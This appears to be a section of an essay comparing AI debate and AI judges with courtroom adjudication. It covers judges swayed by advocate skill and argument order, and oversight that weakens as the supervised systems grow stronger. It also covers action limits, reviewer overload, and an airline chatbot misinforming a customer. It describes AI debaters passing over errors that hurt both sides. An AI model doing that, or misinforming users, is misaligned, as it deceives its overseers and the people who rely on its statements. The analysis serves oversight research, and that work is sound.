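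Using AI judges would make debate cheap enough to apply widely, but may remove its benefit. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Like human reviewers who share a tool, AI judges on a panel were not fully independent. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, lone judges with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than those with the right one.

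### AI judges and stronger advocates

Debate also needs a judge who responds more to the merits of a case than to the skill of the speakers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether AI judges do. They chose 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. In each of 24,000 trials, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, then named a winner. The study used 20 AI judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate judge.

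The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored skill. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference, changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

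A judge may be hard to persuade because it cannot tell the arguments apart. This probably explains the results for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill but changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to have reached their answers independently, since they changed them in at most 19% of trials after reading an argument only for the other side.

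Judges are supposed to be persuaded by better arguments, and these questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show how often skilled advocacy led to a wrong verdict. It also has no human baseline. One of the researchers explains in *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) that getting one would require experimenting on judges. The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports the researchers' concern that parties with better lawyers or more powerful AI advocates would have a systematic advantage.

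A supervisor can use two copies of one model in an AI debate so that neither argues better than the other, but the copies will have the same blind spots. Two different models are less likely to miss the same error, though one of them will usually be the better advocate. The supervisor can correct for this by running each debate twice, swapping the models' sides and the order of the arguments. If the same model wins both times, the supervisor should disregard the verdict. This is an advantage over a trial, because a court cannot make opposing lawyers swap clients and argue the case again.

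Swapping sides does not help a judge who can't follow either argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Opposing lawyers look for the errors that hurt their own client and may leave the rest for the judge to find, as in the Pennsylvania case described earlier. An AI debater has a similar incentive to ignore a fact that damages both sides. In the experiments, one of the two answers was always true, but in practice both may be wrong, and then neither debater gains by saying so.

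Much legal work, including most of the Los Angeles debt cases, has no opponent. The other party to a contract has little reason to point out a mistake in its own favour, and both sides can overlook an ambiguous definition. Most contracts and memos never come before a judge. Even when a case reaches a hearing, there is usually no independent way to establish the right answer, so the accuracy of the hearing is largely unknown.

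### Limiting what an output can trigger

All three methods still depend on someone judging content, and qualified people often do this badly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that about one in twenty papers that expert reviewers accepted at two leading computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that a model had probably invented. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that no filter on open-ended text can catch every violation without also raising false alarms. An imperfect filter could still be useful, and looking up whether a cited case exists is close to a mechanical test.

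Organisations can also restrict what happens after a model produces text. *AGL-1* (2026) argues that when AI systems can use tools and take actions, governance has to shift from reviewing output to controlling action. Its suggestions include approval checkpoints, transaction limits and procedures for undoing a step. A law firm could let a drafting program save a brief but not file it, or let software approve routine confidentiality agreements but no contract above a set value. A court's electronic filing system could hold any brief with an unmatched citation until a person had looked at it.

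Such limits on action reduce the harm from each error that gets past review, so they work even when the reviewer is careless. Better review helps by catching a larger share of the errors.

But a checkpoint needs someone to approve what passes through it, and that person must still judge the content. It also depends on sending them the right outputs, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a study of AI in public services. A model's own confidence may be a poor basis for choosing those outputs. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Some actions, such as signing a contract or disclosing a client's secret, are also hard to undo.

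A checkpoint also fails if more work arrives than the reviewer can read. Naito proposes capping the amount of material that enters review. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3). A firm could adopt such a cap by filing only as many briefs as its partners have time to check. Naito concedes that courts would find it much harder to justify limiting how much each party can file, because access to a court is a right.

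The most serious weakness of limits on an AI system's actions in legal work is that a statement can do harm without triggering them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The chatbot carried out no transaction, so a limit on its actions would not have applied, but a tribunal held the airline responsible for what the customer had read. Similarly, a system that writes a memo with the wrong deadline has not filed or signed anything, but a client who relies on the memo can lose the right to sue.
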